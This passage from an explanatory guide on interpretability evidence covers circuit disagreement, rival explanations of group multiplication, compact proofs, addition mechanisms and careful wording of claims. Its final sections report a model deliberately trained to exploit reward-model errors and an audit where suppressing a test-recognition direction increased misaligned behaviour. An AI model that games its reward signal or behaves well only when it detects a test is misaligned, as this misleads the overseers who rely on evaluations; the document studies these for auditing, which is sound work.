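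Size also contributed to the conflicting statements. When Mahale removed size from the statement, leaving only the dominant layers, 57.3% of pairs still disagreed. Comparing only circuits with the same number of edges reduced this to 27.1% on average. On a nearly identical measure, same-sized pairs disagreed 34–58% of the time when the circuits had up to 2,000 edges, and never when they had 5,000 or more. The largest circuits cover so much of the model that the program describes them all the same way.

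The circuits did contain some information. At a fixed size, statements from real circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% of pairs from randomly chosen edges. This advantage came from smaller circuits. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits agreed with each other more often than real ones did, because random edges spread evenly over the model and nearly always produce the same statement.

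Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits answered correctly. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so their mistakes were almost unrelated. He takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The study has one author and tests one model on one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. His selection rule also discarded 52.3% of the analyses. It rejected 78% of those that used sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit matters). As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for about half of the usable analyses instead of the planned quarter. The 73.2% is therefore specific to this collection of analyses and does not estimate how often two real research teams would disagree.

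### A threshold for reporting

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if it is the most common result and accounts for a large enough share of all reasonable analyses:

$$\pi^* \geq 1-\alpha$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the most common statement, and $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. At the most lenient tolerance he considered, 20%, at least 80% of analyses must give the same statement. For IOI, 41.1% did. Even in the vaguest version he tested, with only two possible statements, the share was 72.9%.

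The rule reveals hidden choices without requiring a regulator to decide which analysis is right. But a false statement could still pass. Random circuits with 1,000 edges would pass perfectly, since they all give the same statement. A researcher could also pass by making the statement vaguer or declaring fewer analyses reasonable. The share is therefore most useful when reported with the list of analyses, the number that failed and the result for random circuits of the same size.

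### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies by Bayat Makou and colleagues and by Mahale differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices of method and data |
| Circuit size | About 400 to 3,600 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
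| Circuit performance | At least 80% of the model's accuracy above 70M parameters | Accuracy from 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Edge overlap | Averages between 0.37 and 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
| Agreement on individual prompts | 78–93% above 70M parameters | 60%, with a kappa of 0.015 |

Poor circuit quality is probably part of the explanation. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and he found them with methods from the EAP family. When Bayat Makou and colleagues made EAP-IG circuits as small as their ACDC ones, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters. There is no reason to expect circuits that barely perform a task to support the same explanation of it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including those where the circuits were highly accurate.

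Some of Mahale's conflicts may also arise because zero ablation and resampling remove different information, so each can correctly identify a different circuit. This difference doesn't arise in the work of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used one ablation method to find all their circuits. Two circuits can also capture parts of the same mechanism but lead to different statements about which layers dominate. For example, the published IOI circuit has heads that detect the repeated name and later heads that copy the other name, so the layers that appear dominant could depend on which group an analysis keeps more of.

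The studies may not conflict on individual prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated, which is almost exactly the range that Bayat Makou and colleagues observed. The kappa for their circuits could therefore also be close to zero. Their evidence that the circuits share a mechanism comes mainly from the transfer tests, which don't require two circuits to fail on the same prompts. Each circuit might contain the main steps of the mechanism but make different mistakes, because each search removed different supporting edges.

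Running both sets of tests on the same circuits could settle this. For IOI, a researcher could use a single ablation method, discard any circuit below 80% of the full model's accuracy, and measure both transfer and kappa. High transfer with low kappa would suggest that the circuits share a mechanism but make different mistakes. If transfer also failed, Mahale's conclusion would be much harder to dismiss as a product of poor circuits or mixed questions.

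## Find out why two methods disagree

Two methods can give different mechanisms for the same behaviour and both be right, if they answer different questions or describe different parts of the network. A researcher should check for this before designing an experiment to choose between the two mechanisms.

### A procedure for diagnosing a disagreement

| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The methods answer different questions, such as which parts are sufficient and which are necessary | Run both with the same ablation, score and prompts, and see whether the disagreement disappears |
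| One account is a more detailed version of the other | Try to derive the coarser account from the finer one, then check the match in the network |
| The accounts cover different inputs | Test each on the other's inputs |
| The accounts leave out different parts | Combine them and see whether the combination explains more than either does alone |
| The accounts make incompatible predictions | Find an input or intervention for which they predict different results, and run it |

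When aligning two methods, it is better to check whether their conclusions converge than whether their circuits do. In thousands of analyses Mahale ran on one task, the choice of ablation and corrupted prompts together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The choice of score accounted for only 0.7%, but it had the largest effect on the conclusion. Standardising only the ablation would have made the circuits more alike but removed very little of the disagreement about what they meant.

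Two accounts may disagree only in their level of detail. For example, one might say that a group of attention heads passes on the position of a repeated name, while the other describes what each head does. If the first correctly summarizes the second, any change to the individual heads' outputs that preserves the position should leave the model's answer the same.

Adding parts to a circuit usually improves it, so combining two circuits needs a control. If each circuit recovers 70% of a behaviour and the two together recover 95%, the researcher should also test each circuit with the same number of randomly chosen parts added instead. If that works nearly as well, the improvement is weak evidence that the two methods found different pieces of one mechanism.

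### Two explanations of group multiplication

A well-known dispute about very small networks shows how hard the last test can be. The networks learned to multiply elements of a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. The main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and has to output the single rearrangement $z$ that has the same effect as doing both. There are only 14,400 possible inputs.

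The network has one hidden layer. Its score for each possible answer is

$$\text{score}(z) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big)$$

Neuron $i$ adds a number that depends on $x$ to one that depends on $y$, then applies the ReLU. Its output, multiplied by the weight $u_i(z)$, raises or lowers the score of each answer $z$, and $c(z)$ is a fixed bias.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representation theory, which replaces each element of a group with a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For a rearrangement of five cards, the matrix can be a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones that records where each card goes. The sum of the matrix's diagonal, called the trace, is then the number of cards that stay in place.

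Their proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for $x$ and $y$ and multiplies them. For each candidate $z$, it then multiplies by the matrix that undoes $z$ and takes the trace. If $z$ is right, all five cards return to their places and the trace is 5. If $z$ has two cards the wrong way round, the trace is 3. The right answer always gets the highest score. (The main representation they found in the network is a four-dimensional version of this one, which lowers every score by 1.)

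Chughtai and colleagues had evidence that looked good. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the hidden-layer directions that carried the main product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 that random guessing would give. Removing the other directions did not raise it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons whose values depended only on which coset a rearrangement belonged to. A coset is a subgroup shifted by one of the group's elements. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the card in position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

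Suppose a neuron checks whether $x$ followed by $y$ has that effect. It could use these numbers, which follow an example from Stander and colleagues:

| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if $x$ moves the card from position 1 to here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if $y$ moves the card from here to position 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If $x$ moves the card in position 1 to position 2 and $y$ moves the card in position 2 to position 5, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If $y$ instead moves the card in position 4 to position 5, the total is 4. A positive total means that the combined rearrangement does not take the card from 1 to 5, and the network raises the scores of the other answers relative to the 24 that do. The ReLU discards negative totals, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover them. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing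 positions identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the five-card task. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that was not concentrated on cosets left accuracy unchanged. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number recording whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

### Why the evidence did not separate them

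Both groups wanted to know what algorithm the network uses, and they studied the same architecture on the same inputs, so the first and third reasons in the table don't apply. The accounts seem to make different predictions, but much of the evidence fits both.

The logits are one example. The trace counts the cards that stay in place after we undo $z$. They are the cards that $z$ and the true answer move to the same position, so the trace also equals the number of these cosets that $z$ and the true answer share. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link, so a correlation between the logits and the trace supports both accounts.

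The ablation has the same weakness. One entry in the product matrix indicates whether the true answer moves a card from position 1 to position 5, so removing the directions that carry that matrix also removes the information the coset account depends on.

Stander and colleagues thought one intervention did separate the accounts. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They called this a strange property that the matrix account did not predict.

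Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried the same interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The interventions still affected performance in the same directions. Using the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045, and swapping the two inputs' embeddings ruined performance. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm.

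Wu and colleagues give a simple reason for the improvement in the five-card networks. The ReLU of $t$ is $(t + |t|)/2$, and the $t/2$ terms cancel across neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal. The intervention was a good test of whether Stander and colleagues understood some properties of the neurons, but it was weak evidence for cosets in particular. The control on a group without usable cosets was an easy way to find this out.

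### What each account left out

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. It is easiest to picture with four cards, one at each corner of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement of the cards is then a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. We can describe each one with a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues did, or by saying which corner goes where, which is close to what Stander and colleagues did. With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

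Each neuron in the new account corresponds to a pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$. To get the neuron's two input values, we move the corners according to $x$ and $y$ and measure how far along a fixed line $a$ they land. There are only five places to land, which is why the neuron takes a few distinct values like those in the table above. Adding up the neurons gives

$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{b,b'} \text{ReLU}(a\cdot b - a\cdot b')\;\, b\cdot M b'$$

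$M$ is the matrix left after we undo both $x$ and $y$ in $z$. If $z$ is right, $M$ leaves every corner where it was.

The right $z$ gets the highest score. If each corner has length 1, the product of a corner with itself is 1, and the product of two different corners is −1/4. Pairs with $b = b'$ have zero weight, so when $z$ is right, every pair that counts contributes a product of −1/4, the lowest possible value. When $z$ is wrong, $M$ moves at least one corner onto another with a higher position along the line $a$ (assuming no two corners have the same position). That pair has a positive weight and a product of 1, which lowers the score.

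Chughtai and colleagues had identified the matrices and said that the ReLU step multiplied them, but had not shown how. Stander and colleagues had identified the cosets but not what made the neurons' values suitable. For example, if positions 2 and 4 in the earlier table had the same pair of values, the total would be zero, falsely indicating a match, whenever $x$ moved the card to 2 and $y$ filled position 5 from 4. They also left the output weights mostly unspecified and did not mention the bias, which was often large.

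The new account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues found, networks learned one of the two four-dimensional representations for five cards much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of corners has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rarer one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the common representation needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

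The dispute therefore arose mostly because each account left out a different part. For a single neuron's input weights, the new description is logically equivalent to the two older observations combined. It also describes how the neurons' input and output weights fit together.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this conflict to argue for better auditing of interpretability research. It says that the third paper found both earlier accounts partly correct but "incomparable due to their experimental methodology". It is fair to call both accounts partly correct, but "incomparable" is harder to reconcile with the work of Wu and colleagues, who used the same task and architecture as the earlier studies and worked out exactly how the two observations are related.

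### How a compact proof can compare explanations

Wu and colleagues also showed that their own account was better than its predecessors. They used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, and takes less computation than checking every input. It saves computation by using an explanation of how the network works to group inputs that the network processes in the same way, so that the proof can handle them together.

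For the card networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's score beats the best wrong answer's.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

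If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof can't guarantee anything for that input, although the network may still be right. A false explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because the third step compares the idealised network with the real weights.

In the account based on corners, the idealised network's scores depend only on $M$, so one run is enough to find the margin for all 14,400 inputs. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The saving is small, but it would grow for larger groups.

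Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on the five-card task. A proof based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible error always exceeded the margin. They did not build a proof from the matrix account, which is too vague to specify what an idealised network should do at the ReLU step.

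Their own explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. They inspected these networks and found that many worked differently from what the explanation described. In some, the line $a$ varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of corners were missing. Among the 55 networks without these problems, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. The older observations about matrices and cosets held in all 100, so those less complete accounts apply more widely.

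A tight guarantee is strong evidence that the idealised network is close to the real one. A poor guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Whoever turns an informal explanation into a proof may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The coset account scored 0% even though it correctly describes part of the mechanism. We also cannot use a proof to choose between two descriptions of the same idealised network, since both would give the same guarantee.

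*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any explanation that describes causes and mechanisms, because a tighter guarantee reflects a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof reflects a simpler one. Gross and colleagues measured tightness and proof length on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each has one attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies it.

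| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the attention, copying and direct routes separately | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third proof is even shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation it relies on is not exactly true of the network.

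The main obstacle to using compact proofs on large models is noise. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation omits is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise is small. A language model has far more components than these transformers, so a compact proof about one would probably guarantee nothing. For now, compact proofs can settle disputes about toy networks, but researchers studying larger ones have to rely on experiments.

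### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have also explained addition in language models in apparently different ways. The trigonometric account comes from the "Clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues (2023) found in a small network trained on modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues showed that it is a special case of their matrix algorithm. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score for each answer $c$ is a sum of terms like

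$$2\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $\omega$ sets how quickly the angle changes from one number to the next. Every term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that several language models add numbers in a similar way.

For 36 + 59, this could work by placing the ten possible last digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart. The 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 is at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 180 degrees. The 5 is at that position, so the answer ends in 5. A slower wave, or a simple measure of size, could supply the rest of the answer.

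*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron might respond when the sum is in the nineties and another when it ends in 5, so together they favour 95 even though neither is enough to determine the answer alone.

Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their attribution graph for 36 + 59, one route estimates the sum. Another contains a lookup-table feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5.

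These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves that repeat every ten numbers or fewer, so "the number ends in 6" and a set of angles can describe the same activations, much as matrices and cosets did. The lookup features in Claude also fit the bag-of-heuristics account, since each is a simple rule that contributes part of the answer.

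The real conflict concerns the step that combines the two numbers. A network that adds angles uses the same operation for every pair of digits. A network with a lookup table has separate machinery for 6 + 9 and 5 + 8. Several obvious experiments would not tell them apart:

- Turning the angle for the 6 by 36 degrees makes it look like a 7. Both accounts predict that the answer will then end in 6.
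- Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 should affect only sums with those digits, because the feature is inactive on all the others. This follows from how the transcoder divided up the activations, so it would be true even if the network added angles.

A better experiment would ablate the network's own neurons. If the network has separate machinery for 6 + 9, removing certain neurons should cause errors on those sums but not on others, including other sums that end in 5. If it adds angles, removing neurons should cause errors across many pairs of digits. The researcher should choose the neurons using one set of sums and test them on another, because a search through enough neurons would find some selective damage by chance.

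The size of the numbers could provide more evidence. Wu and colleagues discuss earlier work on small networks that add angles with ReLU neurons. The strength of the signal in those networks is proportional to

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\right|$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs. On a circle of ten digits, the signal vanishes when the digits are five apart, as in 36 + 51, and is strongest when they are equal. A lookup table has no reason to follow this pattern. Finding it in a language model would therefore favour angles. Its absence would settle less, because networks can combine several waves to cover one another's gaps, and the "Clock" method does not have this weakness at all.

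Each of these results may hold for only some models. Claude 3.5 Haiku could use a lookup table while another model adds angles, and a single model could do both. To test whether the results conflict, researchers need to apply the methods to the same model and the same sums.

### Check the labels on the whole input domain

Some apparent disagreements come from wrong labels. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some of Claude's addition features, and corrected the labels after plotting each feature's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

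A few examples could mislead. Suppose a feature is active on 36 + 59, 16 + 79 and 46 + 29. It might detect that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, or only that the sum ends in 5. Under the first label, the feature would be active at 100 separate points on the grid, spaced ten apart in each direction, and under the second, at 1,000 points along diagonal lines. The labels also imply different mechanisms, since the first describes an input to the calculation and the second its result.

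Most behaviours have far too many inputs to plot, but a researcher can still choose examples on which the candidate labels disagree. Here, 31 + 64 would be enough, because the sum ends in 5 but the two numbers end in 1 and 4.

### What agreement between methods is worth

Two methods can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each gives a wrong explanation 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if a shared flaw causes 15 of those 20 percentage points, both will be wrong about 15% of the time, so the second method adds very little.

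Two methods can share a flaw that comes from their training data. In Olah's toy model, a transcoder learned a memorising feature because one list appeared so often in its data. A second transcoder trained on the same data with the same penalty would probably learn it too. Both would then wrongly indicate that the network had memorised the list.

Two methods can also share an error because both favor sparsity. Michaud and colleagues showed that SAEs can divide a circle into short arcs, with a feature for each. If a language model adds digits by rotating around a circle, two sparse dictionaries might both describe this smooth process as a table of separate cases. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons rather than features from a sparse dictionary, so their results support lookup-like mechanisms better than a second transcoder would, although they studied different models.

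Methods can also agree because they use the same ablation. If two circuit searches both replace the parts they leave out with zeros, both may keep a component only because it supplies a constant that zeroing removes. The circuits would then overlap even if the component had nothing to do with the choice the researcher wanted to explain. In the dispute about card networks, both groups used ablations to show that the parts they had identified mattered. These results agreed but gave no reason to prefer matrices or cosets, because the two accounts relied on much of the same information.

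Before treating two methods as independent, a researcher can list what the methods share and change one item at a time. Examples include retraining one of the transcoders on different text, replacing zero ablation with resampling, or comparing a sparse dictionary with the network's own neurons. It also helps to run both methods on a case where the proposed explanation must be false, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. If both still appear to confirm the explanation there, their agreement on the original network is weak evidence for it.

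## Word the claim to match the evidence

Many readers will see only the sentence that summarizes a result, and it is easy to write that sentence as a claim about how the network works when the experiment shows only the effect of an edit. "These heads move the name to the output" is a claim of that kind. "Ablating these heads lowers the score of the right name" reports only the measured effect, so it stays true even if the researcher has misunderstood the heads.

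In their pilot study of published claims, Joshi and colleagues found wording stronger than the method supported in 53% of claims from abstracts and 53% of claims from elsewhere in the papers, so a shortage of space doesn't seem to explain it. They also describe a paper on where a model keeps factual knowledge. Some passages state that components "store" facts, which the experiments could not establish, while others state that they "mediate" factual predictions, which is accurate.

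### Five strengths of claim

The table below draws on the tests discussed so far. The field has not agreed on it as a standard, and other researchers might reasonably ask for more or less evidence in each row.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would lower the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This feature correlates with a concept | On new texts, the feature is more active when the concept is present, including when its activation is weak | A rival label predicts the activations better, or the feature is often active on unrelated texts |
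| Changing this feature changes the output | An intervention on the original network at a stated layer and strength, compared with equally large changes in other directions | Random directions have a similar effect, or the effect appears only at extreme strengths |
| This path contributes on these prompts | Changing the start of the path changes the middle and then the output as predicted, and holding the middle fixed removes much of the effect | The full effect remains when the middle is fixed, or the method guaranteed the result |
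| This path accounts for a stated share of the behaviour on these prompts | A defined measure of the behaviour, the result with everything else ablated, and the spread across prompts and ablation methods | The share changes greatly with the ablation or the averaging, or random circuits of the same size do as well |
| This is the model's mechanism for the task | All of the above on new kinds of input, with little left unexplained, and tests that rule out rival mechanisms and backup routes | Another mechanism fits as well, a backup route takes over, or the account fails on new inputs |

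A researcher who finds a result listed in the last column can usually keep a weaker version of the claim. Suppose adding a direction to a chatbot's activations makes it refuse more often, but the direction turns out to mix refusal with politeness. Then "the model represents refusal along this direction" is too strong, but "adding this direction increases refusal" is still true.

Lan and colleagues propose a more formal system, with letter grades for claims and a checklist for papers that attribute a behaviour to a small circuit. They also built a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item. The tool could flag a paper that omits an important test, but it couldn't establish that a reported test was a good one, because its only input is the explanation.

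### Rewording one result

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word in the right position, which the researchers label "say D_", "say _A" and so on. These letter features lead to a "say DAG" feature and to the output.

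It would be tempting to write:

> The model forms acronyms by finding the first letter of each word and putting the letters together.

The evidence comes from one prompt, so "forms acronyms" has to become "completes this acronym". The other problems are less obvious.

Some of the influence on the output starts in error nodes, which represent reconstruction errors, and pruning removes other parts of the graph. The claim should therefore be that the model's answer depends partly on this route.

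The word "finding" implies that the researchers know how the model picks out the relevant words, but the graph doesn't explain where attention goes. The model must also take into account the "N" already in the prompt. The graph contains features for being in an acronym that starts with N, but "National" has almost no influence.

The researchers assembled each step in the published diagram by hand from a group of features. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. They grouped these three because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. The "say D_" group has six features, and the "say _A" group has one.

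A label such as "say D_" can suggest a single general-purpose unit that the dictionary doesn't contain. Ameisen and colleagues tested another word by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found that no feature was active on all twelve. The revised sentence should refer to groups of features, so that readers don't expect to find the same features in other acronyms.

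To test the graph, the researchers set every feature in a group to the negative of its original value. They kept attention fixed and intervened over the range of layers with the largest effect on the output. Reversing the features for a word weakened the matching letter features, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". These interventions are coarse, so they support the links in the diagram but not a precise estimate of their strength.

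The result for "say _A" shows why the strength of an intervention matters. Reversing this feature had only a minor effect on the output, while pushing it to five times its original value in the negative direction did have an effect. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that reversal had little effect partly because the group contains only one feature and partly because it acts through "say DA_". That is plausible, but a feature that normally contributes little could also affect the output when pushed this hard. These results support the claim that the feature can influence the output, but not the stronger claim that it is necessary for the output.

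With these changes, the claim becomes:

> On this prompt, an 18-layer model's prediction of "DAG" depends partly on groups of features active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These groups appear to act by promoting individual letters. Reversing each group while holding attention fixed weakened the matching letter features. We have not explained why the model attends to these words or how much other paths through the model contribute to the prediction.

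This claims that a path contributes on one prompt, which is the third row of the table. An abstract could use a shorter version: "On one prompt, features for individual words contribute to an acronym, apparently by promoting its letters." It leaves out most of the details without claiming more than the experiment supports.

### What would justify a stronger sentence

Suppressing features mostly shows that damaging a path disrupts the answer. Editing the path to get a specific new answer is more convincing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland,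 the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that information about the state helps determine the answer. It doesn't establish that the model always works in two steps, because the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so Lindsey and colleagues describe two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Some swaps involving places other than US states needed stronger edits, which they take as a sign that those features may fit the mechanism less naturally.

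The researcher should write down the expected answer before making the edit, since it is often possible to find an explanation for any result afterward. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98. The model seemed to have added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. A researcher who had run only the first experiment could have published this wrong explanation.

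### Completeness scores are not probabilities

A graph's completeness score depends on the share of input that comes from error nodes, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a claim based on the graph is 80% likely to be true. For example, a researcher could use the same graph to support both "the word 'Digital' contributes to this answer" and "nothing else contributes to this answer", but these claims are not equally likely.

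Heavier pruning also lowers the score, even though the model hasn't changed. Pruning hides some of the boxes in the diagram, which doesn't make a claim about the model less likely to be true.

A claim can be wrong despite a high score if the features are mislabeled or the important step happens in attention. A narrow claim that the researcher has confirmed by intervening on the original network can be well supported even if the score is low. We would need a track record to turn scores into probabilities. For example, if independent tests had confirmed 60 of 100 similar claims from graphs that scored about 0.8, 60% would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next such claim.

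### Published cases are a selected sample

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they did not draw at random. They describe their published examples as a biased sample and as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

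We can work out how much this limits a general claim. Suppose the method gives insight on a share $s$ of prompts, and a share $p$ of those show some mechanism. If we know nothing about the other prompts, the share of all prompts that use the mechanism lies between

$$sp \quad \text{and} \quad sp + (1-s)$$

With $s$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.8, the range is 20% to 95%. Narrowing it requires assuming that the failures resemble the successes, which is doubtful. The method does badly when attention is central to the computation and when the text is unusual, so the successful cases probably under-represent mechanisms that depend on either.

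In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, and that changing them changed how the line ended. They found such planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned using features that the transcoder failed to learn. The evidence therefore supports "We found features for planned words in about half of the poems we examined" better than "The model plans its rhymes."

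The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to run those experiments only after choosing their case studies. They are therefore less likely to have picked examples because the interventions happened to work. This makes the individual cases more trustworthy, but it doesn't make them more representative of the model's behavior.

Anyone publishing case studies can help readers by reporting how many prompts they tried, how they chose them and how many gave a usable explanation. A study that explains 18 of 20 randomly chosen prompts supports a broader claim than one that explains 18 of 500, even if both publish the same 18 diagrams.

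### Why absence is harder to establish

A single good example is enough to show that a model has a mechanism, but a researcher who claims the mechanism is absent needs to know that the search would probably have found it.

Suppose that before the search there is a probability $p$ that the mechanism exists, and that the search would detect an existing mechanism with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms, the probability becomes

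$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the probability that a mechanism exists is 50%. If a search that detects a quarter of such mechanisms finds nothing, the probability falls only to 43%, compared with about 5% for a search that detects 95% of them. A positive result from the weaker search can still be strong evidence that the mechanism exists. If that search gives a false alarm only 2% of the time when there is no mechanism, a positive result raises the probability from 50% to 93%.

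(These detection rates are invented. The quarter of prompts on which attribution graphs gave insight is not a detection rate for any particular mechanism.)

Repeating a weak search may not help, because searches that use the same method tend to share blind spots. If ten searches were independent and each had a 25% chance of finding a mechanism, all ten would miss it only 6% of the time. But ten attribution graphs could all miss a mechanism that operates through attention patterns, or one that responds to a rare phrase missing from the prompts.

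Researchers can estimate the detection rate by searching models that contain a known mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They found features related to these errors active throughout its conversations in the assistant role. The result is encouraging, but Lindsey's team knew what the training was meant to produce. Auditors would get a better estimate by searching many models without knowing which ones contain such a mechanism.

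### Findings from model internals in system cards

These distinctions are especially important in a system card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Readers may use it to decide whether to deploy or regulate the model, and they usually can't repeat experiments that require access to its internals.

In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier, researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests. "Subtracting this direction increased misaligned behaviour in these tests" describes the effect of that intervention. "The model behaves well because it recognises tests" is a stronger claim about the model's normal mechanism, and it requires evidence that the direction tracks recognition specifically and that subtracting unrelated directions of the same size does not have a similar effect.

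Another case is the model trained to exploit reward-model errors, whose training encouraged biases such as recommending chocolate in recipes, even where it makes little sense. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph complicates the claim that it did so because of its hidden goal. Features for reward-model biases promoted "chocolate" only weakly, while features for other recipe topics promoted it more strongly. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

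A system card could therefore say that the bias features contributed to this answer and that suppressing them changed it, but that other routes had more influence in the graph. It would be wrong to say that the features were the main cause or that they made no difference. The card should also say that this is one answer from a model that researchers deliberately trained to have the problem.

Results that show no problem need the most careful wording. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a very significant chance that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), they think finding no problem could probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

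Auditors can truthfully write "We found no evidence of a hidden goal" after almost any search, even a poor one. It would be more useful to state which prompts and layers they examined, how much their tools failed to reconstruct, and how often the same procedure found goals that others had planted. Without some estimate of that detection rate, readers can't tell whether a clean result should reassure them.

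### The dispute over standards

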